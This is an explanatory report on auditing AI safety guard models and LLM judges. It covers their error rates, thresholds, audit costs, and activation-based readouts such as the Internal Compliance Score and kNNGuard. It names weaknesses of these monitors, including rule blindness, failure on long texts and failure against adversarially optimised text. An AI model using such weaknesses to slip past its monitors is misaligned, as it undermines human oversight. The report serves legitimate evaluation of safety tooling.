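# Auditing many guard models and LLM judges on a limited budget

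## What guard models and judges do, and what an audit asks of them

A guard model is a classifier, usually a fine-tuned language model, that labels a prompt or response as allowed or not allowed. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to give a grade or label, with or without writing out its reasoning first. Companies that run chatbots place guard models between the user and the chatbot, and researchers use both guards and judges to score the outputs of the models they study. The word *detector* covers both, as well as anything else that scores text for violations, even a simple count of suspicious words.

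Detectors make mistakes, and people reread only a small part of the text that detectors screen. An audit looks for these mistakes by comparing a detector's verdicts with reference labels, which are the verdicts the auditor treats as correct. These labels normally come from human reviewers or a mechanical check. Auditing one detector on one set of texts is a modest job, but the cost multiplies when an auditor compares many detectors on many sets. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare four deployed guard models and a judge across thirteen benchmarks, and built a cheap detector to make that affordable (*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, a preprint from Lexsi Labs). They tested that detector themselves, so their results need support from independent work.

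### Guards with a fixed list and guards that take a policy

Many widely used guards classify text using a list of harms that their makers chose before training. A typical example is Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model that Meta put on Hugging Face on 29 April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025). Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists the model's inputs as an instruction, fourteen categories of unsafe content (such as violent crimes, privacy and elections) and the conversation. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds a line of codes for the violated categories. The operator leaves out the chatbot's reply when checking a user's message, but includes both when checking the reply, because the user's message supplies context.

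Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, follows the same plan with nine categories and a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the setting. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes two variants. One labels a finished prompt or response, and the other labels a response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) while the chatbot is generating it, so an operator can cut the reply off midway. Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 remain standard points of comparison, and *PGuard* (2026), a paper on a newer guard, tests against both.

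These are *fixed-taxonomy guards*, which in normal use never receive the operator's own rule. Suppose a company must delete personal data within ninety days. Llama Guard 4 has a privacy category, but its input doesn't include the ninety-day limit, so its verdict cannot depend on it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) makes the same point about traditional safety classifiers. Developers write a policy, label thousands of examples under it, and train the classifier to separate those that violate the policy from those that don't. The classifier never receives the policy itself, so changing the policy means retraining.

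*Policy-conditioned guards* receive a written rule along with the content. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 with 20 or 120 billion parameters, takes a policy and a text and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A gaming forum could supply a policy against discussing cheats. IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1, an 8-billion-parameter model released in April 2026, returns "yes" if the text meets a stated criterion and "no" otherwise, and the user can switch written reasoning on or off. The criterion need not concern safety. One example in Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1* requires every line to start with a capital letter.

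Google's newest ShieldGemma model checks images rather than text. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes it as a 4-billion-parameter model that covers sexually explicit, violent and dangerous images. For text, Google's *ShieldGemma* overview still points to the first generation, which comes in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. ShieldGemma 2 takes a user-written description of the safety principles and, according to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, is highly sensitive to that description.

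The line between fixed-taxonomy guards and guards that accept policies at run time is blurry. Meta lets developers rewrite the category descriptions in Llama Guard's prompt. Qwen3Guard's prompt also contains policy text, but always the Qwen Team's own, and researchers disagree about how to classify it. Sadhu and colleagues count it as fixed-taxonomy, while *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the bank Capital One, lists it among the guards that accept policies at run time. "Fixed" is best read as describing how operators normally run a guard. An auditor should record the exact text that went into the prompt, since the product's name doesn't show whether the operator changed the policy.

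gpt-oss-safeguard is flexible, but OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it, and that its reasoning takes time and computing power. The basic unit of that computation is the *forward pass*, one run of a text through a model. A guard that outputs a single word needs little more than one pass, while written reasoning adds a smaller pass for every token. On the same hardware, Kazemi Rad and colleagues measured an average of 0.83 seconds per example for an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, which wrote about three tokens. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, at its medium reasoning setting, averaged 22 seconds and wrote about 570 tokens.

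An LLM judge has no special training for moderation, so its prompt has to explain the whole task. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked general-purpose models to choose (A) to flag the content or (B) not to, and to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Researchers also use judges to check existing labels. Hu had two stronger models relabel 150 of the benchmark's items to check for errors in the mapping from older datasets, and agreement was high.

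### Where the verdicts go

Filtering is the most familiar use, and large operators do it in layers. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers to find relevant content, then a slower reasoning model, the internal forerunner of gpt-oss-safeguard, to review it. In some recent launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of the computing power to this kind of reasoning. IBM also recommends its guards for monitoring and spot checks, which can run after the user has seen the reply. Compliance checking is a variant of monitoring in which the operator checks whether outputs obey a data-protection law or a financial regulation, and may later show the record to a regulator.

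Detectors also grade other models. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, uses the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, so any weakness of that guard in Arabic dialects affects the score of every model tested. Developers also use detectors' verdicts to train models. The Qwen Team rewarded a model during training according to Qwen3Guard's labels and report that it became much safer while staying about as helpful. An error in training probably does more damage than the same error in a filter, because it pushes the model towards whatever the guard wrongly accepts instead of letting a single message through.

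### Four questions

An audit tests whether the detector ranks violations above compliant cases, whether its threshold gives acceptable error rates, whether its verdict depends on what it should, and whether the result holds on other data and later versions. A detector can pass one of these tests and fail the next, most easily by ranking cases well but having a poorly set threshold.

A verdict is usually based on a score. When a guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe", it has computed a probability for each word, and the probability of "unsafe" can serve as a risk score. The *threshold* is the score at which the verdict changes from "safe" to "unsafe". If the guard outputs the more likely of the two words, the threshold is effectively 0.5.

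Take an invented guard and 200 cases with reference labels, 100 violating and 100 compliant. To keep the arithmetic short, let the guard produce only three different scores:

- 0.9 for 10 violating cases and 1 compliant case
- 0.3 for 75 violating cases and 9 compliant cases
- 0.1 for the remaining 15 violating and 90 compliant cases

The usual measure of ranking is *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the detector scores a random violation as riskier than a random compliant case, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Pairing each violation with each compliant case makes 10,000 pairs. The violation scores higher in 7,740 of them and ties in 2,035, so the AUROC is (7,740 + 1,017.5) / 10,000, or about 0.88, which most people would call good.

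The verdicts depend on where the threshold sits:

| Threshold | Violations flagged | Violations missed | Compliant cases flagged | Compliant cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, as shipped | 10 | 90 | 1 | 99 |
| 0.2, after adjustment | 85 | 15 | 10 | 90 |

At its shipped threshold this guard misses nine violations in ten. The scores and the AUROC are identical in both rows, and only the cut-off has moved. The pattern is not a curiosity of invented numbers: on regulatory cases far from its training data, Sadhu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.908 for Qwen3Guard alongside an F1 of 0.158 at the shipped threshold. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of violations caught, and is low if either is low. In the table it is 0.18 in the upper row and 0.87 in the lower.)

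Lowering the threshold also raises the *false-positive rate*, the share of compliant cases that the detector flags, here from 1% to 10%. Half of the 200 cases break the rule, and when violations are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. In a stream of 10,000 messages of which 100 break the rule, the same rates would yield 85 caught violations and 990 false alarms. The operator has to decide whether that is acceptable, based on what happens to a flagged message.

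Detectors also differ in which error they make more often. Among the general models that Hu tested as judges, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Llama-3.1-8B would have ranked near the top on a test set of only harmful items, so Hu balanced harmful and harmless items.

Published averages sometimes hide a choice of threshold. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. The Qwen Team reports an average F1 of 90.0 out of 100 for its largest guard on seven English prompt benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best rival, PolyGuard. That average uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark, according to a note to the results. An operator with mixed traffic cannot pick the better mode for each type of prompt in this way. Using one mode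 throughout, the same published scores average 86.2 for strict and 86.3 for loose, both slightly below PolyGuard.

Even the ranking depends on the auditor's choices. A compliance case can be given to a guard as a user's prompt or as a model's response, and Sadhu and colleagues found that WildGuard's AUROC was 0.785 with the first arrangement and 0.875 with the second. They report that an earlier draft of their comparison used the weaker arrangement for three of the guards and understated their scores by up to 0.09. An auditor who tries only one arrangement may therefore underrate a guard because of how the input was formatted.

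Good ranking and a sensible threshold don't show why a detector flags a case. Under the ninety-day rule, a detector should flag a company that has kept personal data for four hundred days. If someone replaces the rule with one that permits two years, the same company complies, and a detector that still flags it was responding to something other than the rule. Sadhu and colleagues call this failure rule blindness and report it in both policy-conditioned and fixed-taxonomy guards. A detector can also learn cruder shortcuts, such as associating a single word with a label. The Qwen Team tried to prevent these by training on pairs of similar requests, such as one for instructions to make a bomb and one for instructions to make a cake, so that the word "make" would not predict the label.

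The last question is how far an audit's results apply beyond the texts and detector version it tested. Operators use detectors on whatever text arrives and replace them when a new version appears. Meta optimised Llama Guard 4 for English and leaves developers to test other languages. A new version can also improve at one task and get worse at another. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* describes Granite Guardian 4.1 as a direct replacement for version 3.3. According to Ollama's figures, its accuracy at checking several formatting instructions at once (averaged over the two classes, so that guessing gives 0.5) rose from 0.458 to 0.844, while its F1 on unfamiliar safety data fell from 0.81 to 0.79. An operator who only filters harmful content would therefore have slightly overestimated the new version by relying on an audit of the old one.

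### What the auditor can see

How many of these questions an auditor can take up, and how cheaply, depends on the *access level*. There are three.

An auditor who sees only verdicts can fill in one row of the table above. They can count errors and test whether changing the rule changes the verdict, but they can't calculate a full AUROC or work out how another threshold would have performed. This limit often comes from the software around a model. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download Llama Guard, but the wrapper described in Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* returns a verdict and categories without a score.

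If a model provides output probabilities, the auditor can use them as scores and compute the table for every threshold from a single run over the data. Commercial services do not always provide them. Hu could obtain the probabilities of the two options from OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini but not from the newer gpt-5.4-mini, a reasoning model whose interface does not return them, and had to leave two of the benchmark's measures blank for that model. The model's stated confidence was still available, but its ten-point scale makes it a much coarser signal.

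The third level is access to activations and weights. *Activations* are the vectors of numbers that a model computes while it processes a text, and weights are the trained parameters that produce them. Open-weight releases such as Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard give this access to anyone with suitable hardware. For a closed model, only the developer and any auditor it lets in have this access. The detector of Sadhu and colleagues needs this access to the model it monitors because it calculates its score from that model's activations during a forward pass.

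## How the cost of an audit grows, and where retraining enters

Access decides which tests an auditor can run, and cost decides how many. Most of the factors multiply. An auditor who adds a second benchmark of the same size doubles the number of verdicts, and one who also tests every item with its rule removed doubles it again. The total is roughly

**Cost = U × (D × B × C × N × P × p + F × f + L × h)**

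where

- D detectors judge B benchmarks of N items each, under C test conditions (such as with and without the rule)
- each verdict takes P passes, at a price of p per pass
- F is the number of fits, meaning calibrations or training runs, and f is the price of one
- L is the number of reference labels, and h is the price of one
- U is the number of model versions the auditor checks

The formula somewhat overstates the cost of updates, because an auditor can reuse reference labels as long as the texts and rules stay the same. If an update changes the responses under review, the auditor has to buy new labels too.

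The cost of a pass depends mainly on the price of GPU time. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts for Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand capacity had sold out. Spheron, which rents out GPUs, gives a range of about $2.20 to $12.29 in *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists prepaid capacity from Amazon at $5.97. The estimates below assume $2.35 and would be about five times as high at the most expensive of these rates.

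The price of a call to a commercial frontier model depends on the number of tokens and the model's rates. The price of a human label depends on whether a crowdworker or a lawyer has to read the case. Both prices are best left as variables until the auditor has quotes.

### Running the guards

Sadhu and colleagues argue that an audit of a whole field needs a detector that can run repeatedly without retraining, and that guard models don't qualify. Fine-tuning a guard requires a large labelled corpus, every verdict requires an extra forward pass, and the guard can't adapt to later changes in the model it protects.

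Their own study is a good test of the point about passes. Each of its thirteen benchmarks has at most 1,500 items per class, or 3,000 in total, so the four guards and the judge produce at most 195,000 verdicts. The slowest guard they timed, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, took 45.3 milliseconds per case. At that speed, the whole comparison takes about 2.5 GPU-hours and costs about $6. Running it under five input conditions would take about 12 GPU-hours and cost about $29.

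These timings may be optimistic. Sadhu and colleagues measured 31.9 milliseconds for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, but Kazemi Rad and colleagues measured 0.83 seconds for a guard of the same name and size. Differences in hardware, batching and text length probably explain much of the gap. Even at 0.83 seconds, 195,000 verdicts take 45 GPU-hours and cost about $106, which is small compared with the salary of the person running the audit.

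The auditor can't avoid the expense of running each guard, because that is the only way to find out what it outputs. A readout that takes little compute can provide scores to compare with the guard's, but it can't replace the guard's verdicts. Sadhu and colleagues obtained those verdicts by running the guards, without any retraining.

### Five hundred fits

Auditors need retraining to test whether a given kind of detector can learn to use a rule at all. Changing the rule in a finished detector's input shows whether that detector responds to it. To see whether the rule helps the detector learn, auditors have to retrain the detector without the rule and compare the two versions.

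Sadhu and colleagues did this with their readout, which they build by subtracting the average activations of violating examples from those of compliant ones. They used twenty regulatory domains and five input conditions: the correct rule, no rule, a shuffled rule, a rule from another domain, and the rule without the case. This design requires 100 fits for one model and up to 500 for five. The published tables report 260 fits, covering all five conditions for one model and two conditions for each of the other four.

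The table compares three ways of producing 500 fits. It is illustrative arithmetic and describes no actual bill.

| Method | Labelled texts | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over stored activations | 20,000 | about 5 | about $12 |
| Fine-tuning on 400 texts per fit | 20,000 | about 10 | about $22 |
| Fine-tuning on 50,000 texts per fit | over 1,000,000 | about 1,080 | about $2,500 |

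For the first row, suppose each domain has 500 pairs of texts, the most in the study. Twenty domains then contain 20,000 texts, and running each text under five conditions on five models requires 500,000 forward passes, which take 4.4 hours at 32 milliseconds each. Sadhu and colleagues report that a refit on stored activations takes seconds, so 500 refits at five seconds each add about 40 minutes. Storing the last token's activations at every layer would take roughly 100 gigabytes.

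The other two rows are based on a training time reported by Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to classify news articles took them 129 minutes for six passes through 50,000 articles, or about 26 milliseconds per article per pass. Six passes through 400 texts, the 40% of a domain that Sadhu and colleagues set aside for fitting, would take about a minute. The five models in Sadhu and colleagues' study average 5.4 billion parameters and would need perhaps three times as long on the same hardware, though an H100 might shorten that somewhat.

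The case for avoiding retraining depends heavily on the kind of retraining. Averaging saves a factor of about 200 over fine-tuning on a corpus the size of a guard's, and the million labels for that corpus would cost far more than the GPU time. If the fine-tuning uses the same few hundred texts as the averaging, the saving is only a factor of two, or perhaps six when model size is included, and an auditor can afford either method.

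Avoiding training is also not the main source of the saving. Sadhu and colleagues trained a small neural network, with about 0.1 million parameters, on the same activations, and it reached an AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.952 for the averages. Producing the activations takes most of the compute in both methods, so training a network this small adds little.

Forward passes are easy to undercount. Sadhu and colleagues estimate that their sweep over twenty domains and twelve models takes "low-thousands of forward passes". But the test sets they list contain about 3,400 texts, so twelve models need about 41,000 passes before any calibration. At 32 milliseconds a pass, that is about twenty minutes of GPU time, so the correction doesn't change their conclusion about affordability.

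### Who could retrain a guard

An outside auditor usually can't retrain a deployed guard, however cheap GPU time is, so avoiding retraining doesn't save the auditor anything. The auditor doesn't have the training data, which Sadhu and colleagues estimate at about 87,000 examples for WildGuard and around a million for Qwen3Guard. The auditor also lacks the maker's training pipeline, including its filtering steps and settings. Anyone can fine-tune a copy of an open-weight guard, but the copy is a different detector from the frozen model the operator deployed, and its mistakes are not evidence about that model.

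Sadhu and colleagues call the readout's need for activations "an advantage for self-monitoring, not third-party auditing". An outsider can instead run the texts through an open model and read that model's activations. This gives the outsider a cheap detector but reveals nothing about the inside of the closed model.

Developers are in a better position, and the argument from updates has some force for them. Fine-tuning a chatbot can make a readout of its activations out of date, and refitting the readout takes seconds. But a guard reads text, so its verdict on a given text is the same whichever chatbot wrote it. Sadhu and colleagues accordingly give each guard one score for all the models it might protect. An update may change the kind of text that reaches the guard, and the guard may handle the new kind worse, but the guard itself doesn't need refitting, so the readout's quick refitting is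 partly a solution to a problem that only the readout has.

### Checking training labels with and without further training

Anyone with the training data can also check whether a detector learned from wrong labels. A common method for this requires retraining, and Li and colleagues measured how much computation a lighter method saves.

The common method for finding wrong labels is *confident learning*. Li and colleagues split the training data into four parts and predicted the labels of each part with a model trained on the other three. If a model that wasn't trained on an example gives its label a low probability, the label is suspect. The method needs new models because a model trained on a wrong label for long enough will usually reproduce it.

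Their alternative uses only the finished model. For each training example they compute the gradient, which shows how training on it would change each weight. They then take absolute values and discard the overall size, keeping the pattern of which weights would change most. A cat labelled "dog" has the content of one class and the label of another, so its pattern matches neither the average pattern for dogs nor the average for cats. The method relabels each example as the closest other class and flags it if the new label gives a better match. Memorising a wrong label shrinks the gradient but largely preserves its pattern, so the method still works when the model's predictions agree with the wrong labels.

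On eleven sets of images with wrong labels, confident learning had a mean AUROC of 0.969 at separating wrong from right labels, and the gradient method had 0.958. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Confident learning estimated the rate of wrong labels more accurately, at 93% of the true rate on average, compared with 74% for the gradient method. However, 94% of the labels the gradient method flagged were wrong, compared with 85% for confident learning.

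The four extra training runs took about 23 GPU-minutes, and the gradient method took 146 seconds for all 50,000 images, which makes it about nine times faster. The paper claims a hundredfold difference because it uses the 14 seconds the gradient method took on a sample of 5,000 images, whereas confident learning produces predictions for the whole training set. A sample is enough to estimate how many labels are wrong, but removing every bad label requires running the method on the full set.

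This comparison used image classifiers, whereas guard models read text. Li and colleagues also tested the gradient method on text, though they didn't compare it with confident learning there, and its mean AUROC fell to 0.723. In most of those tests, once the model had memorised the wrong labels, the method flagged only 1 to 12% of labels when about 40% were wrong. Its time advantage also shrank. With the 1.7-billion-parameter language model, the model in the study most like a guard, checking 5,000 articles took 16 minutes. If the time grows in proportion, checking all 50,000 would take about 160 minutes, longer than the 129 minutes it took to train the model once.

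An outside auditor could use the method without seeing the examples. The owner of the data would run the computation and send only a few numbers per example (eight for a guard with two classes), and the auditor would reproduce every flag from them. When an attack tried to reconstruct images from these numbers, the right image was the closest match among 1,000 candidates in 0.67% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance. Nobody has yet shown that this works for guard models, and the auditor would have to trust the owner to run the computation honestly.

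### Judges, paid calls and labels

Even if running guards is cheap and outsiders can't retrain them, written reasoning can use up an audit's budget. The 195,000 verdicts that cost $6 with a fast guard would take about 1,190 GPU-hours and cost $2,800 with the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, which needs 22 seconds per example. Sadhu and colleagues faced the same limit in a much smaller test of whether detectors apply the rule they receive. To save computation, they ran a judge with step-by-step reasoning on only 160 of the 800 cases.

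The same multiplier applies to paid calls. Providers charge one rate per input token and another per output token. At the same rate, going from Llama Guard 3's three output tokens to gpt-oss-safeguard's 570 would make the output part of the bill 190 times larger. Testing more conditions also means paying full price for the same long policy text in each call, unless the provider discounts repeated input.

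Human labels are probably the tightest limit on an audit. At 31.9 milliseconds and $2.35 per GPU-hour, a guard's verdict costs about two thousandths of a cent. If a label cost ten cents, an invented and probably low price for judging a legal rule, it would cost as much as 4,800 verdicts, and labelling the 39,000 items in the thirteen benchmarks would cost $3,900. Sadhu and colleagues didn't have to pay this because public benchmarks come with labels. An auditor who wants to know how a guard performs on a company's own traffic, or under a rule that no benchmark covers, will have to pay for labels unless a program can compute the answers.

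A cheap readout can avoid the cost of fine-tuning in experiments that need hundreds of fits, and of a second model pass on live traffic. It still needs labels. Sadhu and colleagues set the readout's direction with the ten pairs they advertise, but they use more labelled cases to choose the layer, set the threshold and test the result. A readout also can't replace the reasoning judge, at least for rules. On the 800-case test the readout did little better than guessing, while the judge that reasoned in writing reached an AUROC of 0.849 on its 160 cases. At best, a readout can help decide which cases to send to more expensive reviewers.

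### Three ways to count what a readout saves

How much a readout saves on live traffic depends on what the second pass would have looked like. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, timed a readout in models that take an image together with a text request. They compared it with three designs for a separate safety check:

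- In an *independent pass*, the same model processes the image and the request again with a safety prompt, and writes an answer.
- With a *shared encoder*, the check reuses the model's numerical representation of the image but runs the language part again.
- With a *reused cache*, the check adds the safety prompt to the intermediate results that the model stored for the original request, so the model doesn't have to process the shared part twice.

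With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL handling one request at a time, the independent pass took 95.8 milliseconds, the reused cache 45.3 and the readout 0.234. The readout was therefore 409 times faster than the independent pass and 193 times faster than the reused cache. Zhang and colleagues timed the shared encoder separately, and it took between 52 and 112 milliseconds across two models and several batch sizes. They also checked that the independent pass took longer than the shared-encoder design by the time the image encoder needs on its own. The figures agreed to within 1.9%, so the timings look sound.

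The ratios are harder to interpret because the 0.234 milliseconds cover only collecting stored activations and turning them into a score, not the pass that produced the activations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and justify it by noting that the service has to process the request anyway. That is reasonable for live monitoring, but the ratio still overstates the difference an operator would notice. Processing a request took 68.0 milliseconds in a separate run. Adding the readout brings the total to 68.2 milliseconds, and adding an independent pass brings it to 163.8, or 2.4 times as much.

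When an audit covers stored text, nobody is serving the request, so the auditor has to run the first pass too. The readout then takes 68.2 milliseconds and the independent check takes 95.8, which reduces the ratio between them from 409 to about 1.4. Both ratios are approximate because they combine timings from separate runs.

Sadhu and colleagues set the same condition, listing zero extra passes for the readout only if the monitored model has already processed the text and kept the activations. Text the model has not yet processed needs one pass, and their figure of roughly zero milliseconds also excludes the time and memory needed to capture, store and move the activations. When an auditor feeds in benchmark texts, most of the remaining saving comes from using a smaller model. Sadhu and colleagues' main results use a 1-billion-parameter model, while most of the guards they compare it with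 have seven or eight billion parameters.

Batching narrows the gap further, and audits can use large batches because no user is waiting. Zhang and colleagues report that batching 32 requests cut the time per request from 45.3 to 9.9 milliseconds for the reused-cache check on Qwen3-VL, and from 0.234 to 0.100 milliseconds for the readout. The readout was still faster, but it saved no memory.

The timed checks also differ in how well they detect unsafe cases. On MSSBench, a benchmark of requests whose safety depends on the image, Zhang and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate and tested on unseen images. With Qwen3-VL, the readout caught 29.9% of the unsafe cases, while a similar readout taken from a second pass with a safety prompt caught 55.8%. With the smaller SmolVLM2, the first readout did better, catching 40.3% compared with 26.0% for the second-pass readout. An auditor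 therefore has to measure detection and running time on the same model and the same cases before choosing the faster check.

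## Readouts of activations that need no training

Sadhu and colleagues call their readout the Internal Compliance Score. It averages the activations from examples of each class and assigns a new case to the class whose average is nearer, without changing the model that produces the activations.

### From labelled pairs to a score

Calibration starts with n pairs of texts. One text in each pair describes conduct that complies with a rule, and the other describes a violation. The procedure has five steps:

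1. Run all 2n texts through the model. At every layer (one of the successive stages of the model's computation), store the activations at the text's last token, because only there has the model processed the whole text.
2. At each layer, average the activations of the compliant texts, average those of the violating texts, and subtract the second average from the first.
3. Divide the result by its length, which leaves only a direction.
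4. Score a held-out slice of labelled pairs at every layer, and keep the layer with the highest AUROC.
5. Score another held-out slice at that layer, and set the threshold midway between the average scores of the two classes.

A new case needs one pass through the model and one dot product, meaning that each activation is multiplied by the matching number in the direction and the products are added up. In symbols,

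**d = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖** and **score(x) = a(x) · d**

where

- a(x) is the vector of last-token activations for text x at the chosen layer
- m₊ and m₋ are the average vectors for compliant and violating texts
- ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector

A high score means that the text looks compliant. Guard models usually give high scores to risky text, so an auditor has to reverse one of the scores before comparing them. Sadhu and colleagues caught a reversed sign in their code during development.

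The 1-billion-parameter Llama model used for most of their results has 2,048 activations per token and layer, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two compliant texts have activations (5, 2) and (7, 4), and two violating texts have (2, 0) and (4, −2). The averages are (6, 3) and (3, −1). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the compliant texts in the threshold slice score 5.8 on average and the violating ones 1.6. The threshold is the midpoint, 3.7. A new case with activations (4, 1) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, which is below the threshold, so the readout flags it.

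Using only the last token works better than averaging over all tokens, which lowered the AUROC by about 0.10, but it makes the score depend on how the text ends. When Sadhu and colleagues put the rule after the case instead of before it, the AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.668, so an auditor has to keep the case at the end. The readout also fails when an adversary optimises text against it.

### How many labels "ten pairs" means

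Calibrating the direction on n pairs takes 2n forward passes. That count excludes steps 4 and 5, which need their own passes and labels. Sadhu and colleagues used 40% of each domain's pairs to calibrate the direction, 20% to choose the layer, 20% to set the threshold and 20% for the final test. In a domain with 500 pairs, the direction takes 400 passes and the held-out pairs for steps 4 and 5 take another 400. At 32 milliseconds a pass, all 800 take less than half a minute, so the omission hardly affects the computing bill.

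It matters much more for labels. The paper's main results list "10 pairs" beside the AUROC of 0.952, but that result used directions calibrated on the full 40%, or 200 pairs in the largest domains. With ten pairs the AUROC was 0.939, and with two pairs it was 0.888. Even the ten-pair version used the full slices to choose the layer and the threshold, so in a domain with 500 pairs it needed 210 labelled pairs, or 420 texts, before testing.

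The direction needs few examples. Across 50 random draws of ten pairs, the AUROC within a domain had a standard deviation of only 0.014. An auditor with several related rules can share some of the labels between them. Using the same layer for every domain lowered the AUROC by less than 0.01, and a single direction built from all twenty domains reached 0.953. The threshold is harder to share because the right one differs between domains.

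### Why the readout beat the guards

The main test used OmniCompliance, a collection of regulatory cases that each combine a rule with a scenario. Its twenty domains include European data protection, American health privacy and the content policies of large platforms. The results for detectors that read or classify the same cases were:

| Detector | Calibrated or trained on these domains? | AUROC |
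|---|---|---|
| Small neural network on the same activations | Yes | 0.966 |
| Internal Compliance Score | Yes | 0.952 |
| Latent Policy Guard (4 billion parameters) | No | 0.943 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | No | 0.908 |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | No | 0.875 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion) | No | 0.749 |
| SIREN | No | 0.697 |

Latent Policy Guard takes a written policy and reasons about it internally instead of in text. SIREN is a trained readout of activations.

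The middle column explains much of the ranking. The readout had labelled cases from the domains it was tested on, while the guards had to apply what they had learned from safety data, such as requests for weapons or abuse, to questions about retention periods and due diligence. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge this and don't base their main claim on the comparison.

SIREN's result shows how much those labels matter. SIREN reads the same 1-billion-parameter model as the Internal Compliance Score and has 14 million trained parameters, but it was trained on about 100,000 safety examples and scored 0.697. Access to activations therefore doesn't account for that score's lead. When Sadhu and colleagues withheld all OmniCompliance pairs from calibration, the Internal Compliance Score's AUROC fell to 0.783, below WildGuard and Qwen3Guard.

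The readout also leads Latent Policy Guard by only 0.009 with the full calibration data, and falls slightly behind it with ten pairs. These results give an auditor who has no labelled cases from the relevant domain no reason to prefer the readout's ranking to a good guard's.

### Other ways to read a model

Trained probes use the same activations but fit the weights instead of computing them from averages. A *logistic probe* fits the weighted sum that best predicts the labels. If the first activation in the example above varied widely among texts of the same class for reasons unrelated to compliance, a logistic probe could give it less weight, whereas the difference of averages would still give it 0.6. An *MLP probe* (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network, so it can also use combinations of activations that no weighted sum captures.

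The MLP probe and the logistic probe both do at least as well as the averages. The MLP probe is the small neural network at the top of the table. The logistic probe tied with or beat the Internal Compliance Score at every calibration size from 2 to 200 pairs, although the mean difference at ten pairs was only 0.003. Sadhu and colleagues had expected the averages to do better when labels were scarce, but report no such advantage. The averages are convenient because the auditor doesn't have to run an optimiser or choose its settings, but they don't make the detector more accurate.

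Like the method for finding wrong training labels, GradSafe uses gradients instead of activations. It compares the gradient for a new text with gradients from reference examples. This requires a backward pass through the model as well as a forward one, and Sadhu and colleagues put the time at 200 milliseconds per case. On OmniCompliance, GradSafe reached an AUROC of 0.908 with sixteen pairs of compliance examples as its reference, but only 0.564 with its original safety examples. This is more evidence that labels from the right domain matter more than the type of readout.

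kNNGuard, which Abdelfattah and colleagues introduced, keeps the individual examples and compares each new prompt with them. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, describes how it works. The method stores last-token activations for 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts at nine layers. At each layer, the 13 stored prompts most similar to the new one vote on its label, and closer ones count for more. Layers that separate the two classes better get more weight in the total, so the method needs no held-out slice to choose a layer. A second vote uses vectors from a small text-embedding model, and the final score leans towards whichever vote is more decisive. Because it keeps every example, kNNGuard can cope with a class made up of several distinct clusters, which a single average would blur together.

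Like the Internal Compliance Score, kNNGuard performs worse on long texts. On a content-moderation dataset, Ronchetti found that the activation vote had a mean AUROC of 0.742 across two models for prompts of up to 256 tokens, but 0.554 for prompts of more than 1,000. One cause was that all the stored examples were short. Using long examples for long prompts raised the AUROC on those prompts to 0.722, and reading the activations at every 256th token instead of only the last raised it to 0.828. Neither change required training. Sadhu and colleagues cut texts off at 512 tokens, and on a benchmark of longer transcripts their readout scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. An auditor with long documents should check results separately by length before relying on an overall average.

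### More labels or a larger model

An auditor who runs stored texts through an open model can choose both the model's size and the number of labels. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how both choices affect trained probes. They used 20 models from five families, between 32 and a million labels, and six datasets of their own. Most of the public datasets they looked at were either so easy that a few labels were enough or so small that labels ran out before the probe stopped improving.

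Their datasets consist of pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, a man served in the United States Army (true) or the United States Marine Corps (false). Another dataset pairs the same content with a policy clause it breaks and with one it doesn't.

Wu and Wei define a probe's error as 1 − AUROC and fit it with two formulas:

**E(N) = A × N^(−α)**

**E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)**

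where

- N is the number of parameters in billions
- D is the number of labels
- E(N) is the lowest error that a model of size N can reach, however many labels the probe gets
- A, α and B are constants fitted to each model family and task

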